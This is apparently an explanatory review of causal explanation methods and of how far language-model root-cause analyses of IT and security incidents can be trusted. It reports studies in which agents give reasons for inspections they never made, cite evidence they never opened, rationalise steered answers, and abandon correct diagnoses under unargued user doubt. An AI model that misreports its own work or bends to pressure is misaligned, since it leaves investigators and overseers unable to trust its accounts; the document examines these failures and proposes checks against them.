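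| Mediator | The administrator access | 1.58 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Descendant of the outcome | The traffic spike | 0 | 0.52 | No |
| Collider | A rebuild that follows either a breach or a schedule | 0 | 0.53 | No |

The effects are in standard deviations of the outcome. SHAP measures something different, so what matters is whether each number is close to zero.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, neglect might lead to both expired certificates and breaches, even though the expired certificates don't cause the breaches. If the model has a good measure of neglect, the certificate adds little to its predictions, so the certificate's attribution matches its causal effect. Without that measure, the model uses the certificate as a proxy for neglect and the two no longer match. In the experiment, the confounded feature on its own was almost as strongly associated with the outcome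 as the direct cause was. The confounder does affect the outcome, so giving it credit is correct.

The mediator produces the opposite error, in which a real cause looks almost irrelevant. Once a model's input includes whether an attacker has administrator access, information about how the attacker got it adds little to the prediction. The patch then looks unimportant, although installing it would have prevented the theft. Adding more detailed monitoring data to a model can therefore make the underlying weaknesses seem less important.

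A collider is a variable with two causes, and it can distort the credit given to other features as well as receive credit itself. Suppose an organisation rebuilds every server after a breach and also rebuilds 20% of all servers on a schedule unrelated to breaches. Among the rebuilt servers, 62.5% have had a breach, compared with only 25% of those due for a scheduled rebuild. A model that uses both features will therefore predict a lower chance of a breach for a rebuilt server if it was due for a scheduled rebuild, and the schedule's Shapley value for that server is −0.19. The schedule does not prevent breaches, but it lowers the prediction because it provides another explanation for the rebuild.

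Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose, so a large breakfast could also explain a high reading. Ordinary Shapley values then make it look as if the breakfast lowers the risk of diabetes.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Martin and Haufe's repair, cc-Shapley, keeps the usual weights but changes what the calculation compares. To find the credit of feature X, it intervenes on the other features in the set S instead of observing them:

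$$\phi_{cc}(X)=\sum_{S}w(S)\,\bigl(\mathbb E[Y\mid X,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)]\bigr).$$

Here Y is the outcome and w(S) is the Shapley weight. Intervening on the rebuild cuts the arrows leading into it, so a rebuild no longer says anything about breaches or schedules, and the false link between them disappears. An older method, do-Shapley, also intervenes on X. The three methods give these values for the two examples:

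| Feature | Ordinary Shapley | cc-Shapley | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patch | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Traffic spike | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Rebuild schedule | −0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuild | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

cc-Shapley removes the false credit for the schedule but still ranks the traffic spike first. This is deliberate. Martin and Haufe want an informative symptom, such as high blood glucose, to keep its importance, and they count it against do-Shapley that it gives such symptoms nothing. A SOC that wants to detect breaches has good reason to agree with them. For choosing defences, do-Shapley is the better of the two because only real causes get credit.

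Both methods need a causal graph. Martin and Haufe assume that the graph is correct and that no hidden variable affects more than one of the measured ones, which they admit is usually an oversimplification. Their cc-Shapley values also don't necessarily add up to the score. The server that was due and then rebuilt has exactly the average breach probability, yet its values add up to 0.19. The calculation requires fitting two models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features, so it quickly becomes impractical as features are added.

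In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the graph from the data. They use the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent when others are held constant, then uses colliders to work out the direction of some of the remaining links. A second algorithm uses regression to estimate the strength of each causal path. Causal SHAP multiplies each feature's Shapley value by its share of the total causal strength, then rescales the results so they add up to the change in the score.

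In one test with artificial data, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer and coffee drinking. A standard version of SHAP gave smoking a score of 3.24 and coffee 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35 and coffee zero. Ng and colleagues regard coffee's standard score as an error, but SHAP explains the model, and the model may well have used coffee drinking as a clue to smoking. If so, Causal SHAP's zero correctly reflects that coffee didn't cause cancer in this data, but it hides the model's use of coffee drinking. An auditor checking what the model relies on would want the standard SHAP value.

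The tests of Causal SHAP on two real medical datasets are weaker evidence. They added features in order of importance and measured how quickly the predictions improved. Causal SHAP scored highest on the main accuracy measure, but its lead over the next-best method was less than 0.001 on each dataset. A method also scores well on this test by ranking useful predictors first, whether or not they are causes, so ranking the traffic spike above the patch would score higher than the reverse.

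### Learning to predict effects from a table

FADO, the method that Flaxman and colleagues propose, needs no graph from the user. It takes a table of past cases and estimates the effect of every feature at once. They define the effect of feature i as

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb E[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_i=+1)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_i=-1)],\qquad \tau_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_Y}.$$

The values +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's average, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. With half the servers unpatched, −1 means patched and +1 means unpatched, so Δ is 0.3. For a breach, σ_Y is about 0.43, so τ is about 0.69. For the traffic spike, τ is zero. The definition misses a feature that is equally harmful when very high and very low, because the two effects cancel out. Flaxman and colleagues ran 149 checks for this on real data and found signs of it in three.

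They trained FADO on artificial data, where they knew the right answers:

1. Generate a random structural causal model from one of 11 families, which include linear, curved and partly hidden relationships.
2. Draw a table of cases from it, as if somebody had only observed the system.
3. Calculate the true effect of each feature by intervening in the model.
4. Train a neural network to predict those effects from the table alone.

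After 150,000 rounds of this, which took about 15 hours on one high-end processor, the network can estimate the effects in a new table in about a second on a laptop.

On new linear models, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, which fell to 0.74 with hidden confounders. Using each feature's correlation with the outcome as the estimate scored 0.62 without hidden confounders and 0.60 with them, so hidden confounders removed more than half of FADO's advantage over a method that doesn't separate cause from association. SHAP did worse than this simple method. In a separate comparison, its correlation with the true effects was 0.51 on linear data and 0.48 with hidden confounders, compared with 0.98 and 0.83 for FADO.

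A correct causal model still helps when there are hidden confounders. When Flaxman and colleagues gave do-Shapley the full model behind the data, including the hidden part, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.80 for FADO. On linear data without hidden confounders, FADO scored slightly higher.

FADO is better at separating causes from non-causes than at measuring effects. In the five small structures, it estimated an effect of almost exactly zero for the confounded feature, the descendant and the collider. But it estimated 0.66 for the direct cause, whose true effect averaged 1.33.

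FADO did badly on the test most similar to the traffic spike. Flaxman and colleagues used data on 42,613 customers from a marketing experiment in which a company randomly chose who would receive an email. They added a column consisting of the outcome, whether the customer visited the website, plus some noise. Like the spike, this column was a consequence of the outcome and could not affect it. SHAP ranked it first. FADO estimated its effect as 1.03 instead of zero, and estimated an effect of about zero for the email, which did have an effect. FADO had succeeded with descendants in artificial data but failed here, so a SOC could not rely on it to dismiss the spike.

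FADO did better on 124 real clinical and social trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. Random assignment had already removed confounding from these trials, so anyone who knew which column held the treatment could have calculated the effect by subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's.

Another limit is that the main version of FADO handles up to 15 features, while the intrusion datasets discussed earlier have between 32 and 91. A version for 64 features reached a correlation of only 0.36 when most features were densely connected, and 0.76 when each had few direct causes.

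### Why the same data can fit different causes

The drop from 0.95 to 0.74 is not just a weakness of FADO that better training could fix. Different causal models can produce exactly the same data, and no amount of that data can then show which one is right. All four of the following stories fit the patching data perfectly:

| Causal story | Reduction in breach probability from patching | Reduction from suppressing spikes |
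|---|---|---|
| A missing patch leads to breaches, which cause spikes | 0.3 | 0 |
| Spikes overload a firewall and lead to breaches, after which attackers disable patching | 0 | 0.82 |
| Breaches cause both spikes and missing patches | 0 | 0 |
| Neglect causes both missing patches and breaches, and breaches cause spikes | 0 | 0 |

In the first three stories, the breach is between the patch and the spike, and only the direction of the arrows differs. The PC algorithm would correctly link the patch to the breach and the breach to the spike, but it could not determine the direction of either link. Timestamps would settle the directions. If the missing patches came before the breaches and the spikes came after them, the second and third stories are false.

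Timestamps do not rule out neglect as the explanation. Suppose that half of the servers are neglected, that 80% of these lack the patch, and that only 20% of the well-run servers do. Attackers breach half of the neglected servers and none of the others, regardless of patching. Neglected servers make up 80% of the unpatched group and 20% of the patched group, so the breach probabilities are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as before. If an organisation patched every server because of these figures, attackers would still breach a quarter of them.

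If the organisation had recorded which servers were neglected, it could compare patched and unpatched servers within each group and average the results:

$$P(B\mid \mathrm{do}(U=u))=\sum_n P(B\mid U=u,N=n)\,P(N=n),$$

where N is neglect. This is called adjustment. In the fourth story it would show that patching has no effect. It works only if the recorded variables include enough of the common causes, and the data cannot confirm that they do.

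Flaxman and colleagues work through an even simpler case. Two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.6, and either could cause the other. On FADO's scale, the effect of the first on the second is 1.2 if the first is the cause and zero if it isn't. If both possibilities are equally common in training, the best estimate is 0.6, which is wrong either way. They prove that no method using only such data can have a smaller worst-case error. FADO's uncertainty estimates understate this error. On data of this type, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time.

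Extra assumptions can make it possible to tell cause from effect. A method called LiNGAM assumes that all relationships are linear, that the noise isn't normally distributed and that there are no hidden confounders. On data with five features that met these assumptions, the correlation between its estimates and the true effects was 1.00. The correlation fell to 0.31 when random neural networks generated the relationships instead.

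### What 106 healthcare breaches can show

Real breach data raise all of these problems at once. *Applications of Causal Modeling in Cybersecurity* (2020) tried to estimate how the type of a breach affects how long it takes to discover and how many records are lost. It used a public database that sorts security incidents into hacking, malware, misuse by insiders, error, physical theft and social manipulation such as fraudulent email. Of the database's 8,363 incidents, 1,839 concerned healthcare, and only 106 of those had every value the analysis needed.

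The researchers drew a causal graph with the attacker's relationship to the organisation, the number of employees, the type of breach, the method of discovery and the two outcomes. They say the order of many variables came from "personal interpretation". They then used propensity score matching. For hacking, this means estimating how likely each incident was to be a hack given its background variables, and comparing each hack with a breach of another type that had a similar likelihood.

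Hacking, insider misuse and physical theft appeared to lengthen discovery time, while error and social manipulation appeared to shorten it. The study wrongly describes the negative estimates as minimal impact, when a negative effect would mean faster discovery. For records lost, only hacking had a positive estimate, and it was very large.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with random values in place of the breach type, a placebo that should have an effect near zero. When the placebo replaced hacking in the analysis of records lost, the estimate was instead negative and about as large as those for the other five types of breach. This suggests that those five estimates are mostly noise or bias. The estimate for hacking clearly differs from the placebo's, but the researchers think it is exaggerated, probably because the data contain no organisations without a breach.

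The estimate compares hacking with other kinds of breach, such as a lost laptop. A manager deciding whether to pay for protection against hackers wants to know how many records the organisation would lose with and without that protection. The estimate doesn't measure that difference, because without the hack there might be no breach at all, and the database has no such cases.

Someone who presents the estimate for hacking as an effect should disclose the following:

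- **The comparison.** The estimate compares hacking with other types of breach and not with the absence of one.
- **The common causes.** It assumes that the variables used for matching cover everything that influences both the type of breach and the loss. The quality of an organisation's security probably influences both, and the graph doesn't include it.
- **The overlap.** Matching needs similar incidents of both kinds. Outsiders probably carry out most hacks and insiders most misuse, so good matches may be scarce.
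- **The selection.** The analysis covers breaches that somebody discovered, reported and described fully. US healthcare organisations must tell the media about breaches that affect more than 500 people, so large losses are more likely to become public. If the type of breach also affects reporting, being in the database is a collider, and restricting the analysis to the database can create a false link between the two.
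- **The measurement.** Records lost is a scale from 0 to 6, and each organisation decides what counts as a record.
- **The failed check.** The placebo result belongs next to the estimate.

Among 106 reported healthcare breaches, hacks tended to involve larger losses than other types, but the data cannot show how much of the difference hacking caused. An attribution method could not determine this either. A SHAP chart of a model trained on the same 106 incidents would probably rank hacking near the top too, and would show none of these assumptions.

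### Does an explanation need a causal model?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts the questions people ask of explainable AI into three groups, about the data, the workings of the model and individual decisions, and matches them to association, intervention and counterfactuals. He proves that the true structural causal model is enough to answer them all, and that any other model gets at least one of them wrong. He argues that explanation methods disagree because they have no common target, and that the true causal model would provide one.

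The second half of the proof is less impressive than it sounds, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its premises. Karimi defines a complete and accurate answer as one that matches the true model, and assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one question. Only the true model can then answer every question correctly. He defends the result as an ideal to aim for, much as statisticians compare real classifiers with a perfect one that nobody has.

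His practical argument is stronger. When conditions change, usually only some causal relationships change with them. If attackers began copying data slowly enough to avoid a spike, spikes would become almost useless for predicting breaches, even though they are the best predictor in the server example. Patching would still reduce the probability of a breach by 0.3, so an explanation based on the patch would still hold.

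Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reply that causal methods don't solve the problems of explainable AI. Causal claims depend on assumptions about confounders, measurement and the form of the model, and often on experiments. These conditions are hard to meet with large neural networks. They think an attribution explains the model, not the world, and can at best suggest a hypothesis about causes. They would have experts test a system's outputs instead of explaining the system to its users, just as doctors used acetaminophen safely for decades based on clinical trials, without fully understanding how it works.

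The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Both papers accept that an attribution alone cannot justify a claim about what an intervention would do. Karimi and Haufe both co-wrote the reply, and Karimi concedes that the true model is rarely accessible, that the data often fit several graphs, and that attributions may be good enough for finding patterns or biases.

They leave open how much causal knowledge a particular explanation needs, which depends on the question. Explaining why a model gave a server a score of 0.92 requires no causal model of breaches, because anyone with access to the model can change its inputs and see how the score changes. Explaining why the organisation should patch the server requires a causal claim, but only about the effect of patching. The acetaminophen example supports this, since a clinical trial can establish a drug's causal effect without a complete model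 of the body.

A SOC could run a similar trial. Few organisations can patch every server at once, so they could choose the order at random and compare the servers patched early with those still waiting. Random order removes any link between neglect and when a server is patched, even if nobody has measured neglect. With breach probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, about 30 servers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the probabilities were 0.4% and 0.1%, the trial would need about 4,300 servers in each group. Many organisations don't have that many servers and would have to rely on observational data and the assumptions needed to infer causes from it.

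## Can an AI's account of the root cause of an incident be trusted?

Root cause analysis means finding the original fault or action behind an incident and the path by which it spread. A trial can show what patching does on average, but not what caused a particular incident. Investigators can't rerun the incident with one thing changed, so they have to work backwards from the records it left. Large language models can now read those records and write an account within minutes, but a wrong account can be as fluent as a correct one.

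### What the model has to work out

Most tests use microservice applications, in which many small programs, or services, call one another to do a job such as processing an order. The model usually works from three kinds of record. Metrics are measurements over time, such as a service's error rate. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Traces follow a request from one service to the next and show how long each step took and whether it failed. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's task as naming the faulty component, classifying the fault and giving the path along which it spread.

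Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, followed several systems through the same failure in a demonstration online shop. The shop ran on Kubernetes, software that runs copies of each service and forwards calls to them. The forwarding rule for the inventory service matched none of its copies, so calls from the shopping-cart service had nowhere to go. A complete answer would be:

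- **Component:** the inventory service.
- **Fault:** a forwarding rule that matches no running copy.
- **Path:** inventory, then cart, then the website's front end.

The records pointed to cart, although the problem was with inventory. Cart's error rate rose from 0.017 to 0.325, while inventory produced no errors because no calls were reaching it. The only sign of trouble in inventory's own records was that its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none.

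Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, found the right service in seven commands while running on a mid-tier model, GPT-6 Luna. It compared every metric before and during the failure and found log lines in which the inventory service refused connections from the cart service. It then compared the timestamps, which showed that the inventory service served requests until 01:59:22 and the refusals began at 01:59:23.

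Two agents built for root cause analysis used the same model and blamed cart. One, FoA, followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs. The other, mABC, traced the chain of calls downstream but looked only at calls that services had received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving them. Two statistical methods, which rank metrics by how sharply they rise, did no better. They put inventory's falling request count second to last out of 373.

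Bi and colleagues counted "inventory" as a correct answer, but an engineer couldn't tell from it what to repair. A refused connection could also mean that the inventory program had crashed, and restarting the program would not fix the forwarding rule.

The same three questions apply to an intrusion. For server D, the component was the database server, the fault was an account with no password, and the path ran from the database login to the downloaded files and then to the scanning. But the benchmarks described below cover only software and data failures. Researchers caused many of these failures on purpose, so they know the answers. An intruder can use a valid account so that nothing looks abnormal, delete logs, or plant misleading text in logs that the model will read. Models may well do worse on intrusions, but these benchmarks don't measure how much worse.

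### How often models find the cause

Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models, the largest of which had 104 billion parameters. Each model received a list of alerts and had access to a graph of the system's components and their dependencies. In some runs the model had to answer in one pass, while in others it could explore the graph with tools, with or without writing a plan first. It then gave three ranked hypotheses.

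On GAIA, the easier of two datasets, Llama 3.3 working from a plan gave a valid path in at least one of its three hypotheses 78% of the time. But the three included the right component with the right type of fault only 29% of the time. A path only had to exist in the system graph to count as valid. In the shop, a path also exists from cart to the front end, so an account that wrongly blamed cart would pass. On the harder dataset, drawn from the OpenRCA benchmark, no model named the right component with the right type of fault in more than 9% of cases, even with three attempts.

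More data did not always help. The models got worse at finding the component when the researchers withheld metrics, and worse at naming the type of fault when they withheld logs. But withholding traces usually improved the results, apparently because there were so many trace alerts that the models missed rarer and more useful signals.

The researchers also read samples of the models' reasoning and sorted the mistakes into 16 kinds. The examples in the last column apply their categories to the shop.

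| Group | Reasoning failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming unsupported causes; relying on weak evidence; fixing on one hypothesis too early; faulty logic; self-contradiction | Stating that inventory logged errors |
| Specific to root cause analysis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that observed a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence about that copy; choosing evidence arbitrarily | Blaming cart because cart logged the errors |
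| Procedural | Not revising a belief; treating imagined tool results as real; endless speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic errors | Still blaming cart after reading that inventory refused its connections |

GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the runs for these failures and found about five per run. Four types were associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer: fixating on one hypothesis, repetition, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief. The failures may not have caused the wrong answers, since a hard case could produce both. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels, but on only 30 runs.

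Surprisingly, correct answers were more common when the model blamed the observer of a symptom or relied on weak evidence. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to having required three hypotheses, because a model with one good answer would pad its list with poor ones. A SOC that asks for three possible causes will probably see the same padding.

These were small or old models, and newer ones do far better at naming the component. In late 2026, Bi and colleagues ran a test with 90 cases from eight public datasets, scoring only whether the system's first answer named the right component.

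| System | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna with Codex | 68.9% |
| Best purpose-built agent, averaged over three mid-tier models | 53.3% |
| Best method without a language model | 38.9% |
| Random guessing | 5.5% |

Stronger models were also more consistent. Over three runs of each case, GPT-6 Luna solved about a third of the cases on some runs but not others, compared with 7% to 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Running a weak model several times and comparing its answers would therefore expose many of its mistakes. This works less well with a strong model, because most of Sol's remaining errors recurred on every run.

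Real incidents are also messier than these cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 candidates and rejected 194, including 56 whose records contained no sign of the fault, but an organisation has to deal with an incident even when its records are poor.

### Correct causes without evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having investigated it. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) measured these lucky guesses in *DataTrace*, a benchmark of faults in databases and the programs that feed them. In their main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. The error began in an exchange-rate table that supplied the previous day's rates, then passed through a payments table and a revenue table to the dashboard.

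The accepted evidence path π\* consists of the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables. If V is the set of objects that the agent opened, its evidence recall is

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{|V\cap\pi^*|}{|\pi^*|}.$$

A correct answer counts as a lucky guess if its ER is below one half. In the example, two agents name the exchange-rate table. One inspected the whole path and scores 1. The other read little more than the dashboard figure and a log, and scores one third.

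Seven commercial models from mid-2026 found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, but 18% of a typical model's correct answers were lucky guesses, made without the evidence to support them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the right cause in 68.8% of cases and had the evidence to support it in 58.6% of all cases. The share of correct answers that were lucky guesses ranged from 15% to 23% across the models and did not clearly fall as accuracy rose.

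"Lucky" is a slightly unfair word for many of these guesses. All 75 came from cases with an explicit error, where the message often pointed to the answer. In the other cases, where a number was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence. An agent that reads "column not found" and names the renamed column has made a reasonable inference but hasn't checked it. Anyone who accepts its diagnosis is relying on an error message they could have read themselves.

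The measure counts only one evidence path per case, although an agent might establish the cause in another way. It also records what the agent opened, which may differ from what the agent used. An agent that opened every table would have perfect recall, so Kwok and colleagues also report a score that penalises indiscriminate searching.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, instead examine how a fault spreads. They injected a known fault in each of 500 cases, so they could trace its effects forward and label every step. Across 11 models, the agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About 19% of the diagnoses that named a correct service therefore lacked a sound causal account. That is close to the share in the database tests, though the two studies measure different things.

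The agents identified the exact set of faulty services in only 20.7% of cases. The 87% that Bi and colleagues report is compatible with this result because they scored only the first answer. If only inventory were faulty, an agent that listed inventory, cart and the front end, in that order, would be correct by that measure but wrong if the exact set were required. Accuracy figures for such systems should therefore be quoted with the scoring rule used.

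Many accounts are weakest at explaining how a failure spread from its source. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations by language-model agents and found that even when an agent identified the correct component, the path it traced from there was often incomplete, especially in the links between affected services. An incident commander needs those links to decide what to isolate, so identifying the correct component may not be enough.

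### Scores that reward restating the symptoms

In some tests, a model states the cause in free text and is scored on how similar its answer is to what the engineers wrote. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) show in *CloudIR-Bench* why this is a poor measure. They collected 950 public incident reports from five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub, and gave eight models a summary of each incident that left out the cause.

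In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the equipment or software that spreads traffic over many servers. The model attributed the problem to a failure in the file-upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer is wrong and too vague to act on, but it scored well because it shared words such as "file upload" and "users" with the engineers' text. Engineers tend to write that a symptom happened due to a cause, so a model can copy the symptom from the incident summary and earn much of the score without identifying the cause.

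The researchers therefore judged 375 answers from three of the models by hand. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and seven of those were precise. On BERTScore, which compares meanings and not just words, every model averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on every service. These scores look respectable, but they vary so little that they are a poor guide to whether a model found the cause.

The models, which included GPT-4.1, were not the strongest available even at the time, and they had no logs or metrics to search. A summary saying that email arrived late often doesn't include the cause, so in many cases the best answer would have been "unknown". The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of their 276 failures.

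### Does the stated reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Even an account that names the right cause and gives a sound path may be unfaithful, meaning that something other than the evidence it cites produced the answer. The direct test is to remove that evidence and see whether the answer changes. When Kwok and colleagues withheld the logs but kept the precise description of the symptom, accuracy hardly changed. When they also made the description vague, both accuracy and lucky guesses fell. Much of the accuracy in those tests came from the wording of the symptom, so an account that credited the logs would have been plausible but unfaithful.

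A model's conclusion can also contradict its own reasoning. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, describes cases in which a model correctly wrote that a third factor explained a correlation, then declared the causal claim valid anyway. He doesn't say how often this happened. He also cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models rationalised wrong answers that a prompt had steered them towards.

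Chang's remedy is to use a second model as a judge. Without access to the right answer, the judge checks only whether the conclusion follows from the stated reasoning, and sends the answer back if it doesn't. This catches contradictions, but Chang acknowledges that wrong reasoning will pass if it is consistent. The judge also can't determine whether the reasoning produced the conclusion or the model wrote the reasoning to fit it.

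An easier check is to compare the agent's account with a log of its actions. Castro and colleagues' defence agent gave reasons for inspections that the simulator had apparently discarded, and a log of completed actions would have exposed this. In tests by Riddell and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 (4B) explored the system graph in only 23% of the runs in which it chose its own steps, yet the task still required it to state a path. On GAIA, only 2% of its three-hypothesis answers included a path that existed. An agent that never opened a record can't have relied on it, although opening a record doesn't prove that the agent used it.

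### Changing the diagnosis under pressure

An incident commander who doubts a diagnosis will naturally ask the model to think again. Chang tested the effect of such requests with 304 short written scenarios, each containing an argument about what an intervention would do. Chang asked the model whether each argument was sound, then challenged its answer, right or wrong, with a prompt such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

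| Model | Correct before the challenge | Correct after it | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

Doubt that contained no argument left four of the five models less accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about one in four, and the 100% in its row is based on only about ten wrong answers. When the user instead argued for the faulty conclusion, it had almost no effect on most of the models.

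GPT-5.2, the newest model in the table, did much better than the Claude models. The figures are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave during an incident, because all five models are now old and the scenarios were general, with no logs to consult. They do show that a changed answer is not new evidence. A commander will learn more by asking which record would distinguish inventory from cart than by asking whether the model is sure.

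### Tying each claim to a record

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation system used by Meta, the owner of Facebook, that combines several remedies. One AI agent leads the investigation and gives separate questions to other agents, which query live systems. Diviner keeps a list of hypotheses, each marked as supported, refuted or unresolved, with links to the observations behind that status. Each observation includes its source, time range and query result. A similar past incident may suggest a hypothesis, but only current evidence can support it.

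Diviner also has rules for queries that return nothing:

| Result of the query | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Data | Possible evidence, once the software has checked its source and scope |
| A valid search with no matches | Possible evidence against a hypothesis, but only for the systems and times searched |
| An invalid or refused request | Nothing |
| A timeout or a failure of the system queried | Nothing |

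These rules prevent a common mistake, in which an agent reports that a symptom is absent when its search has failed. But an empty result from a valid search can still be hard to interpret. In the shop, a valid search for errors from inventory would have found none, and the service at fault would have looked healthy unless the agent also checked how many requests inventory was receiving. Empty results are even harder to interpret in an intrusion, because the intruder may have deleted the matching records.

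Before Diviner reports a conclusion, a separate agent checks it against the cited evidence and returns unsupported claims as questions to investigate. If time runs out, Diviner gives a partial assessment and lists the gaps. This is better than a forced guess, because a wrong lead can occupy people who are needed elsewhere.

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the scored investigations and gave a useful direction, such as the right subsystem, in 60%. It averaged 80% for groundedness, which measures how far its claims followed from the evidence they cited. An account can therefore cite real observations accurately and still miss the cause. An AI judge gave these scores, and experts audited its work. The evaluation left out incidents without a reliable reference answer.

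Incidents where responders used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation than other incidents. Incidents were not randomly assigned to use Diviner or not, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of incident involved. Diviner typically offered its first useful hypothesis after seven minutes, so it plausibly did save some time.

### Who should choose the evidence?

Diviner lets its agents revise their plan as they go. In *EviRCA* (2026), by contrast, ordinary code detects and extracts the evidence, and the language model only reasons over the result. The argument for this design is that open-ended exploration is expensive and unstable. The design also makes auditing easier, because a reviewer knows exactly what evidence the model received.

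Bi and colleagues tested a version of this idea, though not that system itself. Fixed rules selected the evidence, and the model answered in a single call. GPT-6.1 Sol got 74.4% of the cases right this way and 87.0% when it investigated freely through Codex. The gap was smaller for GPT-6 Astra, at 82.2% and 86.7%. A SOC that needs repeatable investigations might accept the lower accuracy. But fixed rules can leave out the decisive log line, as FoA's procedure did in the shop, and a reviewer who sees only the selected evidence will miss it too.

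### Checking each causal step

A citation shows that an observation exists, but a causal account also needs each link to hold. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) breaks each of 103 incidents into three or four steps, from cause to impact. It has 661 checkpoints in total, nearly all with a numerical condition. For the shop, a checkpoint might require the agent to show that inventory's request count had fallen below a set value, not just mention the metric. Three engineers revised the labels for each incident, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Responders have no such answer key during a live incident.

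Software can still apply simpler checks without one. Riddell and colleagues recommend testing whether the evidence is sufficient, whether causes come before effects and whether each link exists in the system graph. These checks can reject a bad account, but passing them doesn't prove an account is correct. For example, an account that blamed cart for the front end's errors would pass the last two checks.

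Some evidence suggests that checks help agents find the cause. *Beyond Fault Localization* reports a prototype, DiagGuard, built around the failures that recurred in the paper's 5,000 investigations. It improved accuracy in naming the component in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. These results don't show whether the paths also improved.

Training can also encourage agents to check the evidence before they answer. Kwok and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with a reward for inspecting the evidence path. The share of lucky guesses among its correct answers fell from 16.3% to 5.4%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. Training it only to imitate model investigations raised the share of lucky guesses to 52.1% and lowered accuracy to 17.1%. However, the reward used the same measure as the test, so part of the improvement from reinforcement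 learning could come from learning to open the right tables without making more use of them.

### What a person can confirm

Diviner only advises, and people decide how to respond. They also control changes to its knowledge. When reviewers find a recurring gap, the system can propose a new diagnostic procedure, but the procedure takes effect only after it is replayed on past incidents and the engineer who owns it approves it.

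Human confirmation adds little if the person only reads the account and finds it convincing, because people also make mistakes about causes. It adds more when the person tests a prediction that could fail. In the shop, an engineer could correct the forwarding rule and see whether inventory's requests returned. This test, an intervention in the sense of a structural causal model, would distinguish a bad rule from a crashed program. Ghosh and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which undoing a suspected software change fails to restore the service. That result weakens the claim that the change was the only cause still active.

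How much engineers can learn about the cause from a repair depends on which repair they choose. Restarting everything may fix the shop but destroy the evidence of which fault was responsible. Engineers also can't always wait for the most informative test, because customers need the service back.

The response to an intrusion usually can't confirm its cause in this way. Disconnecting server D stopped the scanning, but it would have worked however the attacker got in. Setting a password afterwards would close one route without showing that the attacker had used it. To verify an AI's account of that break-in, an investigator would have to open the database's connection records and check whether the login at 03:42 used the account with no password.

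## Do explanations help security analysts decide better?

An investigator uses an AI's explanation of a breach well when they check it against the underlying records. A busy analyst may instead find the explanation convincing and check nothing, which is a form of overreliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating decisions to it.

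Research outside security has mixed results. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Security work includes both easy and hard checks. An analyst can check in seconds whether an address is on a list of known attackers, but may need to phone an employee to find out whether a foreign login was innocent. Only experiments with analysts can show which effect is stronger, and the main ones so far don't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the verdict it accompanies.

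### How well analysts explain alerts on their own

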